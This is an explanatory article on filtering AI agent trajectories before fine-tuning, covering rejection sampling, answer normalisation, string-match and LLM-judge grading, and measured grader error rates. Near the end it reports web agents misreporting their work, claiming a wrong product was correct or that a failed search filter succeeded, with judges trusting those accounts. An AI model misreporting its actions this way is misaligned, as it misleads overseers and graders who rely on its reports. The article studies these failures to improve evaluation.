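# Filtering agent trajectories by correct answer and corrected errors before fine-tuning, and the risks of string-match grading

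## What is an agent trajectory, and why are trajectories filtered before fine-tuning?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Given a task, it runs code, searches the web or edits files, reads what the tool returns, and continues until it gives an answer or runs out of turns. A trajectory is the full record of one such run, from the task to the final answer. Developers collect thousands of trajectories because training a model to reproduce competent runs makes it a better agent. Some runs are poor, so developers usually discard part of the collection before training. The most common method, an outcome filter, keeps a run only if its result passes a check, often a comparison of the final answer with a stored one. Some developers also apply an error-correction filter, which selects runs by whether the agent corrected its own mistakes. Both filters are automatic and sometimes misjudge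 a run.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of an attempt, including reasoning and tool calls. Each step in a trajectory consists of the model's reasoning, its action and the observation that follows, such as a table of numbers, a web page or an error message.

Suppose a user asks a data agent, which answers questions by querying tables, what share of the orders placed in 2023 were returned. The agent first queries a column called "return", and Python raises a `KeyError` because the table has no column with that name. In the second step, the agent lists the columns and finds "returned". In the third, it queries that column and gets 0.125. It then answers "12.5%". This matches the answer in the dataset that the question comes from, so the run counts as a success despite the error in the first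 step.

Real logs look much the same. *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents to answer questions about weather data. It includes a run in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to find the continent with the lowest average humidity at a certain air pressure. The model's first script crashed because it used a dimension that the data lacked. Its second script ran and returned Antarctica, which was the stored answer.

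That stored answer is called the reference answer, or sometimes the "ground truth" or "gold answer". The grader is the program or model that decides whether a result is correct. For a question like the one about orders, the grader can compare the characters of the two answers, which is called string matching. Other tasks have no answer to compare. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. For programming tasks, the grader usually runs tests on the finished code.

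### The training loss and the filter

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of what it should produce, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If a stronger model generated the examples, that model is called the teacher and the model being trained is called the student. The teacher and student can also be the same model. In *ActICL* (2026), a method for training agents that gather their own context, each model learns from about 4,000 of its own successful runs.

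Write trajectory *i* as a sequence of tokens $t_{i,1}, t_{i,2}, \dots$ and let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token. The loss that training tries to make small is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \sum_l m_{i,l}\,\log p_\theta\left(t_{i,l} \mid t_{i,<l}\right)$$

The term $m_{i,l}$ is 1 for tokens that the agent wrote and 0 for everything else. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines this mask explicitly, and other work routinely uses it. The `KeyError` remains in the student's context for predicting what comes next, but the student does not learn to write such messages. For the agent's own tokens, the logarithm penalises the student for giving a low probability to the token that came next, so training pushes the student towards saying and doing what the recorded agent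 said and did.

The filter is the weight $w_i$, which equals 1 if the grader accepts trajectory *i* and 0 if not. Setting every weight to 1 trains the model to imitate the whole collection, including the failures. The reason to filter is that imitation training does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) states that failed runs in the training set teach the model to imitate erroneous actions.

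*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) derives the same weight from a reinforcement learning objective. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, and is trained to raise its average reward. In the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, each sampled solution's term is multiplied by that 1 or 0. Filtering and then fine-tuning therefore approximates a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which failures are neither rewarded nor penalized.

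A rejected run has a weight of 0 and drops out of the sum, so the student doesn't learn to avoid what the agent did in it. A weight of 1 applies to the whole run, so training on the orders example teaches the student to query both "returned" and "return", because the agent wrote both. Developers can also set $m$ to 0 for chosen steps to exclude them from the loss (loss masking), but the outcome filter alone doesn't distinguish between steps.

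### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

The standard way to produce and filter the runs is rejection sampling fine-tuning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the name to statistics. When a distribution is too complicated to sample from directly, statisticians sample from a simpler one and discard the draws that fail a check. Here the simpler distribution is the model's output, and the target distribution is good runs. Lambert describes the version for chat models, where a trained reward model scores the candidates and developers fine-tune on the best. For agents, the check is more often pass or fail.

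The developer first samples *k* runs for each task, with enough randomness that the runs differ. The value of *k* depends largely on cost. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) samples up to 100 solutions per school mathematics problem. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trains agents that talk to the user while they work, samples four runs per scenario. In *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), the teacher model, Kimi K3, attempts each programming task in several agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw) so that the student model does not come to depend on the conventions of one.

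The grader then checks each run, and the developer discards those that fail. In SWE-smith, a collection of about 25,000 runs on programming tasks, 61% did not solve the task, according to Slinko and colleagues. The pass rate depends heavily on the model that generates the runs. On the weather questions used by Yu and colleagues, 31.7% of the runs by a 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit with the required tool, compared with 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Their filter also required a correctly formatted answer and no infrastructure failure, so a matching answer is often only one of several conditions.

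Many of the remaining trajectories are nearly identical, so the third stage keeps only some of them. The smallest model in Yuan and colleagues' experiments found the right answer in an average of 53.3 out of 100 attempts per problem, but those correct solutions contained only 5.25 distinct lists of equations on average. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution for each list. Training on all the correct solutions, including duplicates, gave similar accuracy but took much longer. Yu and colleagues instead keep at most two runs per question, which prevents questions that the model answers reliably from dominating the training set.

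Developers then fine-tune the model with the loss given above. Some stop there, while others repeat the cycle with the improved model. In the version that Lan and colleagues describe, the student first trains on the teacher's successful runs, then samples its own runs, adds the successful ones to the pool and trains again. After enough rounds, it can outperform the teacher. Zelikman and colleagues also repeat the cycle, but they restart from the original model each time to limit overfitting.

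### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the orders question. Five end in "12.5%", two in wrong numbers and one in "0.125". The last answer is also correct, but a grader that requires identical characters will reject it, which is called a false negative. A more lenient grader might accept any reply that contains "12.5%", but it would then produce false positives by accepting wrong answers such as "either 12.5% or 14%".

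The table shows the four possible cases, with invented counts for 100 runs.

| | Grader accepts: run kept | Grader rejects: run discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Result truly correct | True positive (48) | False negative (12) |
| Result truly wrong | False positive (2) | True negative (38) |

Recall is the share of truly successful runs that the filter keeps, here 48 out of 60, or 80%. Precision is the share of kept runs that are truly successful, here 48 out of 50, or 96%. A filter with low recall discards many good examples, while one with low precision lets too many bad ones into the training set. The developer can't calculate either number from the kept data alone, because someone has to establish by other means which results were truly correct.

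### Where the method came from

In 2022, STaR brought the loop of generating, checking and retraining to language-model reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process. The trained model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, almost level with the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. Problems that the model never solved added nothing to its training, so for those they showed it the correct answer as a hint, then trained it on the resulting reasoning as if there had been no hint.

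A year later, Yuan and colleagues applied the simpler form, without hints, to school mathematics and called it "rejection sampling fine-tuning". LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems, rose from 35.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 41.7% with 100 samples per problem, and to 49.3% when they pooled samples from several models.

Two papers from October 2023 extended this method to agents in the present sense, both with GPT-4 as the teacher. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned smaller models on 500 successful runs in which GPT-4 answered questions with the help of a Google search tool. Llama-2-7B's exact-match score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, rose from 14.8% to 26.2%. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covered six kinds of task, including household simulations, online shopping and databases. It started from 35,341 task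 instructions and ended with 1,866 trajectories. It kept only runs with a reward of exactly 1, except in web navigation, where so few runs qualified that it lowered the threshold to two thirds.

### Two assumptions

Filtering by outcome rests on the assumption that a trajectory with a matching answer is a good demonstration. Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume only that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is of better quality than reasoning that leads to a wrong one. Later claims are stronger. *Self-Explore* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, states that a correct final answer strongly indicates error-free reasoning when the space of possible answers is large, as it is with numbers. Zhang and colleagues write that rejection sampling "ensures that the retained trajectories are correct and contain useful experience".

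A large answer space gives some protection against lucky matches, since few botched analyses of the orders table will produce 12.5% by accident. Yes-or-no questions give much less, because a coin toss passes half the time, and Chen and colleagues included such questions in some of their training mixtures. A run can also reach the correct result and still not be worth copying. If the agent had filtered for the wrong year and the share had happened to be the same, the table above would still count the run as a true positive, because precision and recall measure the grader's verdicts on results, not how the agent reached them. Filtering can also leave unwanted habits in the training data. The filter in *Never Stop Thinking* capped how many words an agent could speak before its final answer, to make it less talkative. The surviving runs were close to the cap of 120 words, the student copied them,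 and the median only fell from 101 words to 97.

The other assumption is that a corrected error is worth imitating. It goes back at least to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who collected 7,139 runs of agents that act by writing Python in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. They deliberately kept runs in which the model ran into errors and later fixed them, reasoning that the model typically reflects on its mistake at that point and that a student model could learn to debug its own work.

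Yu and colleagues, by contrast, favour runs with fewer errors when a question has more than two eligible runs, though they still allow runs with repaired errors into their training set. They would put a run that queried "returned" at the first attempt ahead of the run that made an error with "return", whereas Wang and colleagues would favour the latter because it recovered.

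## How is a final answer compared with the reference answer?

Before a developer can choose between a clean run and one that recovered from an error, a grader has to establish that both ended in the right answer. For questions with a stored answer, the grader usually works as a short pipeline. It extracts the final answer from the trajectory, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form, for example without capitals) and compares it with the reference answer, normalised in the same way. With $E$ for extraction, $N$ for normalisation and $C$ for the comparison, the verdict on a trajectory $\tau$ with reference answer $r$ is

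$$g(\tau, r) = C\big(N(E(\tau)),\, N(r)\big)$$

In an outcome filter, this verdict becomes the weight $w_i$ in the training loss. If the comparison returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, the developer also has to choose a cut-off.

### Extracting the answer

Agents like to explain themselves, so developers tell them where to put the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, instruct their search agent to write the answer between two tags and to leave out detailed explanations. The grader ignores everything outside the tags. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, use the same device, and a run that ends without a properly tagged answer scores 0 whatever the agent found. No comparison rule can repair that kind of false negative, because the comparison never takes place. (Both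 papers use the grader to reward an agent during reinforcement learning, but the calculation is the same as in a filter.)

A function call can replace the tags. In *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a data-analysis agent ends its run by calling `submit_answer` with the claims that make up its answer, so the grader doesn't have to search through prose.

Specifying the answer format in the question also helps. Jin and colleagues test their agent on InfiAgent-DABench, a set of 257 questions about single data files, and each question specifies the form of the answer. If the orders question had asked for a percentage with one decimal place, an agent that followed instructions would not have answered "0.125".

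### Normalising it

A common method converts the text to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) list these steps in *s3* for the grader they use to train a search agent. The method works well for names. For example, "The Beatles." and "beatles" become the same string.

This normalization works badly for numbers. Deleting all punctuation removes the decimal point and the percent sign, so "12.5%" and "1.25%" both become "125", and an answer ten times too small matches the reference. A minus sign typed as a hyphen is also deleted, so a loss matches a profit of the same size. Removing articles can also cause errors, since it reduces "Vitamin A" to "vitamin".

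A normaliser for data questions should therefore keep decimal points, minus signs and percent signs, but delete the comma in "1,250". Deleting commas fails on a German spreadsheet, where "12,5" means twelve and a half. Each normalisation step makes some different strings identical, and it is safe only if those strings mean the same thing throughout the dataset.

### Comparing strings

Exact match accepts an answer $a$ if, after normalisation, it is identical to a reference answer. Many datasets store several acceptable answers per question, so Wang, Wei and colleagues define the rule over a set $A$:

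$$\mathrm{EM}(a, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(a) = N(a^*) \text{ for some } a^* \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding "0.125" and "one in eight" to the accepted answers for the orders question would prevent two false negatives. But the developer has to think of each variant in advance, and "1/8" and "12.5 percent" would still fail.

Containment is more lenient and accepts an answer if a reference answer appears anywhere inside it. "The share returned was 12.5%" therefore passes even though the extraction step left a whole sentence. But "112.5%" also passes, because it contains "12.5%". Jiang and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing whole tokens (here, words or numbers separated by spaces) instead of characters.

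Whole-token matching doesn't handle negation. "That statement is not true" contains the token "true", so Jiang and colleagues removed all yes-or-no and true-or-false questions from their training data. Whole-token matching also accepts hedged answers such as "either 12.5% or 14%". Wang, Wei and colleagues apply the rule to the documents their agent retrieved, not to its answer, to check whether the search found the reference answer.

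Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let $|a|$ and $|r|$ be the numbers of tokens in the answer and the reference, and let $c$ be the number they have in common, counting repeats. Word-level precision is $P = c/|a|$, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference. Word-level recall is $R = c/|r|$, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. (These describe a single answer, unlike the precision and recall of a filter.) F1 is their harmonic mean:

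$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2c}{|a| + |r|}$$

Normalisation turns the full sentence into "share returned was 125", which has four tokens. One of them matches the single token of the reference, so $P = 1/4$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.4$. If the normaliser had kept "the", $F_1$ would have been 0.33.

Wan and colleagues cite seven earlier projects that trained research agents with F1 as the reward. They object that a wrong answer can score highly if it shares most of its words with the reference. For example, if the reference is "10 July 1990", the answer "11 July 1990" shares two of three tokens and scores 0.67. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep that wrong date and discard the correct sentence about the orders.

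### Comparing values

For numerical questions, the grader can convert both answers to numbers and accept a small difference:

$$|a - r| \le \varepsilon\,|r|$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a reference of 12.5%, the grader accepts 12.4% and rejects 12.3%. Some tolerance is necessary because agents round. *VeriGraph* prompts the agent to give three decimal places, so it would report a share of 0.1254 as 0.125, which is off by about 0.3%.

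The right tolerance depends on the quantity. A relative tolerance of 1% is reasonable for a share of orders but far too loose for a year, because if the correct answer is 2023, it accepts every year from 2003 to 2043. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 is tiny for revenue in dollars, but if the correct answer is a share of 12.5%, written as 0.125, it accepts anything between 11.5% and 13.5%. If the parser drops the percent sign without dividing by 100, it compares 12.5 with 0.125 and rejects a correct answer.

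Symbolic equivalence goes further by treating the answers as mathematical expressions. A computer algebra system subtracts one from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. It accepts "1/8" for 0.125 and $x(x+1)$ for $x^2 + x$, but rejects 0.33 for 1/3 unless the developer adds a tolerance. Both methods fail on "one in eight" unless another program first translates the words into a number or formula.

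### Asking a language model

An LLM judge uses a prompt instead of a formula. It receives the answer, the reference and usually the question, and returns a verdict. In examples from Jiang and colleagues, string matching fails but their judge correctly accepts "twenty-five" for "25" and "3 kilograms" for "3 kg". The judge doesn't need to be a large model. Wan and colleagues grade with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which gave the same verdict as a model that costs five times as much in 97.6% of cases.

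What counts as correct depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. *s3* instructs its judge to check whether the response contains any of the reference answers, and does not give it the question. A judge that followed this instruction literally would also accept hedged answers.

Calling a model for every run costs money and time, so Jiang and colleagues use a cascade. A cheap string check runs first, and the judge runs only if that check fails:

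$$\mathrm{GenAcc} = \mathrm{span\_check} \lor \mathrm{judge\_check}$$

"Span" means whole-token containment after normalisation, and $\lor$ means "or". The judge is a compressed version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during training and Claude 3 Haiku during evaluation.

Because an answer passes if either the string check or the judge accepts it, the judge can overturn a rejection but never an acceptance. The cascade therefore corrects the string check's false negatives but keeps all its false positives. For example, "1.25%" normalises to "125", so the string check accepts it and the judge never runs. Jiang and colleagues evidently ran into a similar problem. They skip the string check on medical tests, where most questions are multiple choice, because it can accept wrong answers. A developer who worries more about bad runs in the training set than about losing good ones could require both checks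 to agree, but "0.125" would then fail again.

The table below applies the rules to six possible answers to the orders question, whose reference answer is "12.5%". Normalisation and F1 use the recipe that deletes all punctuation, while containment compares the original characters. The numeric rule extracts the number from the sentence, converts percentages to fractions and allows a 1% difference. The last column assumes that the judge is right whenever the cascade calls it.

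| Answer | Truly correct? | Exact match, original text | Exact match, normalised | Containment | Token F1 | Numeric | Cascade as in *s3* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12.5%" | yes | accept | accept | accept | 1.0 | accept | accept (string) |
| "0.125" | yes | reject | reject | reject | 0 | accept | accept (judge) |
| "one in eight" | yes | reject | reject | reject | 0 | reject | accept (judge) |
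| "The share returned was 12.5%" | yes | reject | reject | accept | 0.4 | accept | accept (string) |
| "112.5%" | no | reject | reject | accept | 0 | reject | reject (judge) |
| "1.25%" | no | reject | accept | reject | 1.0 | reject | accept (string) |

The six answers are deliberately awkward, so the table doesn't measure how often each error occurs in practice. But it shows that a rule that looks stricter is not always safer. Exact match on normalised text accepts the wrong answer "1.25%", while containment on the original characters rejects it.

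### Answer checks in recent agent pipelines

In papers on agents, a filter that keeps "matching" answers may well rely on a model's judgment. *WebWatcher* (Geng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web and running code. GPT-4o generated the trajectories, and the filter kept those whose final answer matched the reference. The appendix contains the prompt for this comparison. A judge model receives the question, the reference and the agent's answer, and returns A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted.

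The prompt illustrates these grades with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. "Malia and Sasha" is correct without the surname, and so is a reply that gives both names but expresses uncertainty. "Malia" alone is incorrect, as is "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", so an agent can't pass by listing extra candidates. For numbers, the prompt accepts near matches such as "3518" for "3518.17", a difference of only 0.005%. It sets no limit, so the judge would have to decide whether "13%" is close enough to "12.5%".

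This check and two others, a review of each step by GPT-4o and a minimum of three tool calls, left about 8,000 trajectories for fine-tuning. Geng and colleagues give no separate count for the answer check. Oddly, the run with the `KeyError` in the orders example would meet the minimum because it made exactly three calls, while a run that queried "returned" straight away would not.

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent for long web research. A judge checks whether the response is semantically equivalent to the reference, given the question. Its instructions allow for differences in formatting, capitalisation, word order and minor points of language. This suits their data because their generated questions mostly ask for the name of an obscure person, organisation or thing, and names rarely raise the problems with units and rounding that percentages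 do.

The pipeline discards a trajectory at the first check it fails. Runs with failed tools, a broken format or an unsuitable length (for the generated tasks, below 8,192 or above 131,072 tokens) therefore never reach the answer judge, which saves judge calls. Trajectories that the judge accepts then go through a final review of overall quality. About 33,000 trajectories passed every check. Zhou and colleagues also released 66,000 questions, but dividing one number by the other doesn't give the pass rate, because they don't report how many runs they sampled and some of the training tasks came from other datasets.

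*VeriGraph* is the closest of these systems to the orders example, because its agent answers questions about tables by writing Python. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, produced the trajectories. A judge then scored each final answer against the reference or, for tasks with no single right answer, against a rubric (a list of criteria). Jin and colleagues discarded low-scoring trajectories but don't state the cut-off.

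For the later reinforcement learning stage, Jin and colleagues publish a grading scale from 0 to 3. When a question has a reference answer, a response earns 3 if it is accurate and complete, 2 if it is right on the main point but misses minor details, 1 if it contains serious errors, and 0 if it is empty or irrelevant. The reward is the score divided by 3, so a partly right answer earns partial credit. A filter, however, must either keep a run or discard it. If it used the same scale, the developer would have to decide whether a score of 2 is high enough to keep the run.

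The number kept is also hard to compare with the other two. The main text gives roughly 36,000 training examples after filtering, while an appendix table gives 42,000. Many of these are single steps that Jin and colleagues cut from longer trajectories, with the earlier steps as context, so presumably far fewer whole runs passed the answer check.

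## How often does string matching misgrade agents?

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label the runs of web agents and found that hand-written grading rules rejected 44% of the successful ones. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rejected is probably nearer 10%, though it varies a lot with the grading software. LLM judges are the usual remedy. In 2025, they rejected fewer successful runs than the rules did but accepted many more failed ones. The newest judges are much stricter.

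### Web agents

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models. The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping, posting on forums and updating schedules in office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning and recorded whether each trajectory had achieved its goal. For GPT-4o's trajectories on WebArena, one of the benchmarks, a second expert agreed with the first in 89.3% of cases, so a few of the apparent grading errors are probably mistakes by the experts.

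Measured against the experts' labels, the benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. A developer who used these rules to filter a collection with 100 truly successful runs would keep 56 of them and discard the other 44, and would also keep about 11 failed runs.

In one of the lost runs, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered with a full sentence that named Acadia National Park. The rule accepted only the bare name, so it rejected the run. A containment check would have accepted it.

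Rules other than string matching also contribute to the 44%. Some check the final web address or a page's content, and VisualWebArena's rules can also check images. Lù and colleagues give one recall figure for all the rules together.

The losses also differ between models, as the success rates (in %) show. Llama 3.3 can't process images, so it did not attempt VisualWebArena.

| Agent | WebArena, experts | WebArena, rules | VisualWebArena, experts | VisualWebArena, rules | WorkArena++, experts | WorkArena++, rules |
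|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4 | 18.4 | – | – | 9.2 | 3.5 |

On WebArena, the rules scored Claude 24 points lower than the experts did, but Qwen2.5-VL only 4 points lower. The rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o ranked first with the experts but tied for second under the rules. The oddest result is on WorkArena++, where the rules moved Qwen2.5-VL from third place to first. A developer who picked a teacher model by its rule-based pass rate there would choose Qwen2.5-VL, which the experts ranked behind both Claude and GPT-4o. Rules that require a bare name would fail more runs from a model that tends to answer in full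 sentences, which may explain part of the difference between models.

### Mathematical answers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied false negatives on a much larger scale in *TinyV*. A model with 7 billion parameters attempted each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times. 226,000 responses had the right format but failed Prime Verifier, a rule-based grader that also recognises some equivalent formulas. Two language models regraded these responses, and the study counted the 87,000 (38.5%) that both accepted as false negatives. A manual check of a random sample of 200 found only one mistake.

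The 38% is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract of *TinyV* applies it to all of the model's responses, so the figure doesn't show what share of correct answers the grader rejected. That share can be roughly estimated. Four attempts at 250,000 problems make a million responses, so the grader accepted at most 774,000. If all of those were correct, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The share is higher if the grader accepted fewer responses or if some of the accepted ones were wrong.

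This estimate fits the figures in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. The survey cites an average recall of 86% to 93% for rule-based graders on mathematics, with a precision of at least 99%. On general science questions, recall falls to between 35% and 58%.

The share of rejections that are mistaken depends on how good the agent is. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that are truly correct and $\beta$ the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, the mistaken share of its rejections is

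$$\frac{\beta s}{\beta s + (1 - s)}$$

If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers ($\beta = 0.1$), 2.4% of the discarded runs are correct for an agent that succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and 66% are correct for one that succeeds on 95%. So although the grader is equally strict in both cases, most of the runs that the filter discards from a strong teacher model may be correct.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the false negatives by cause. The most common cause was natural language, where either the response or the reference contained words as well as symbols. The next was formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. Among problems from CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

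### An audit with constructed answers

Both studies rely on people or models to decide which answers were truly correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting reference answers in ways that have a known effect on their meaning. Some rewrites, such as adding a full stop, cannot change the meaning, so any rejection by a grader is a false negative. Others, such as adding 1 to a number, do change it, so any acceptance is a false positive. Xin applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders.

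A grader can also crash or time out before returning a verdict. Xin counts these cases separately, because otherwise a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have correctly rejected them all. The table shows the results for rewrites that preserve the meaning.

| Grader | Accepted, of all answers | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of answers with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser based on DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
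| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic checks | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

Agents don't produce the rewrites in equal proportions, so these figures aren't estimates of recall on real runs. Xin also scored each grader only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the rows cover somewhat different answers and aren't quite a ranking.

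With Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, Math-Verify accepted the LaTeX code for one half but rejected the same code followed by a full stop. These failures are much easier to fix than errors in parsing complicated formulas, which people had previously blamed.

All of the cascade's failures on equivalent answers were crashes. A filter that treats crashes as rejections still discards those runs, but a developer can find crashes in a log and send the answers to another grader. Mistaken rejections are harder to catch because they look the same as justified ones.

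The cascade was also the only grader that accepted numbers that were off by one. Its numeric check allows a relative difference of 0.01%. Adding 1 to a reference $r$ is a relative change of $1/r$, which is within that tolerance when $r$ is at least 10,000. So the cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. If the orders question had asked for the number of orders and the reference was 48,210, the cascade would have accepted 48,211.

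The graders handled percent signs and introductory phrases inconsistently. In a small test with 20 answers, Math-Verify's default setting accepted all of those with a percent sign, while its plain-expression setting and the string normaliser accepted none. When Xin put "The answer is" in front of a correct answer, these three graders accepted between 28% and 49% of the results. Xin attributes this to differences in what the graders are designed to do and doesn't count it as an error. A developer who filters runs with one of these graders could still discard a correct run because the agent wrote "The answer is 12.5%".

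### Rounded numbers on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic, the model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. In between, a researcher found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible.

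Grading errors account for only part of the increase, because the second score also came from a different scaffold, the program that lets the model act as an agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the new scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and the corrections raised it to 95%. The benchmark's developers checked the agent's answers to eight tasks by hand and marked all of them correct. They removed a ninth task because its code needed a dataset that was no longer online.

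The developers had in fact tried to allow for rounding. They ran each task three times themselves and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. For three runs with mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$, the usual formula gives approximately

$$m \pm 4.97\,d$$

If the code produces the same number each time, $d$ is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, so the grader was strictest on the calculations that were easiest to reproduce.

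These errors went unnoticed while agents were weak. When the developers built the benchmark, the best agent scored about 20%, and most answers graded as wrong were in fact wrong. The developers concluded that automatic grading had worked well for about 80% of the benchmark and that the rest needed checking by hand.

### Are LLM judges more accurate?

Lù and colleagues also tested 12 LLM judges on the web trajectories. These judges had a harder job than those in *WebWatcher* or *OffSeeker*, because they received no reference answer. They read the task and a record of the run, usually with the final page, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, and a recall of 83.1%.

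Those models are now old. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave newer judges 292 of the same trajectories, 32% of which were successful. The last two columns of the table show what each grader would keep from a collection with 100 successful runs, assuming the collection resembles the one tested.

| Grader | Tested by | Precision | Recall | Successful runs kept | Failed runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
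| Benchmarks' own rules | Lù and colleagues | 83.8% | 55.9% | 56 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | Lù and colleagues | 69.8% | 83.1% | 83 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Lù and colleagues | 64.3% | 89.8% | 90 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Subramanian | 81.1% | 65.2% | 65 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Subramanian | 89.3% | 54.3% | 54 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Subramanian | 88.9% | 34.8% | 35 | 4 |

Replacing the rules with GPT-4o would have added 27 successful runs and 25 failed ones to the training set. The newer judges are stricter than GPT-4o. Opus 5.5 has slightly higher precision than the 2025 rules and about the same recall, while Haiku 5.5 discards almost two thirds of the successful runs.

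The two studies are only roughly comparable because Subramanian used fewer trajectories, gave the judges no screenshots and cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step. Based on the percentages, Opus 5.5 accepted only 56 runs, 50 of them successful, so the 95% confidence interval for its precision is wide, from about 79% to 95%.

Precision and recall also depend on a threshold. Subramanian's judges returned a probability of success, and a run passed at 0.5 or above. Kev-4B, a small model built for quick yes-or-no decisions, had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall at that threshold. When Subramanian raised the threshold until Kev-4B's precision roughly matched GPT-5.6's, Kev-4B's recall fell to 29.3%. A fairer comparison is the chance that a judge gives a random successful run a higher probability than a random failed one. This was 93.3% for Opus 5.5 and 88.7% for Kev-4B. A developer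 who finds Opus 5.5 too strict could therefore lower its threshold and accept some loss of precision.

The mistakes that Lù and colleagues describe all arise because the judge reads a record written largely by the agent. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning and passed the run.

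Judges also overlook missing steps. An agent asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box put the right cereal in the cart but never paid, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In a third kind of case, the agent had the requested travel time on its screen but reported the task as impossible, and the judge missed the error.

Showing the final page to a judge based on GPT-4o mini improved its precision only slightly, from 60.7% without the page to 61.5% with a text version, 64.5% with a screenshot, and 62.1% with both. Recall rose more, from 73.9% without the page to 86.1% with the text version. These results suggest that the judge accepted runs mainly on the basis of the agent's own account.

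In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human reviewers re-examine every run that the automatic grader failed. They prefer evidence from the state of the website, then screenshots, the results of actions, and the final answer. The agent's own notes come last and can never override what the reviewers observe. Reviewers change a failure to a success only if the run demonstrably met the requirements and the grader rejected it for a reason such as formatting or an overly strict string match. Runs that the grader wrongly passed still count as successes, as with the cascade in *s3*.

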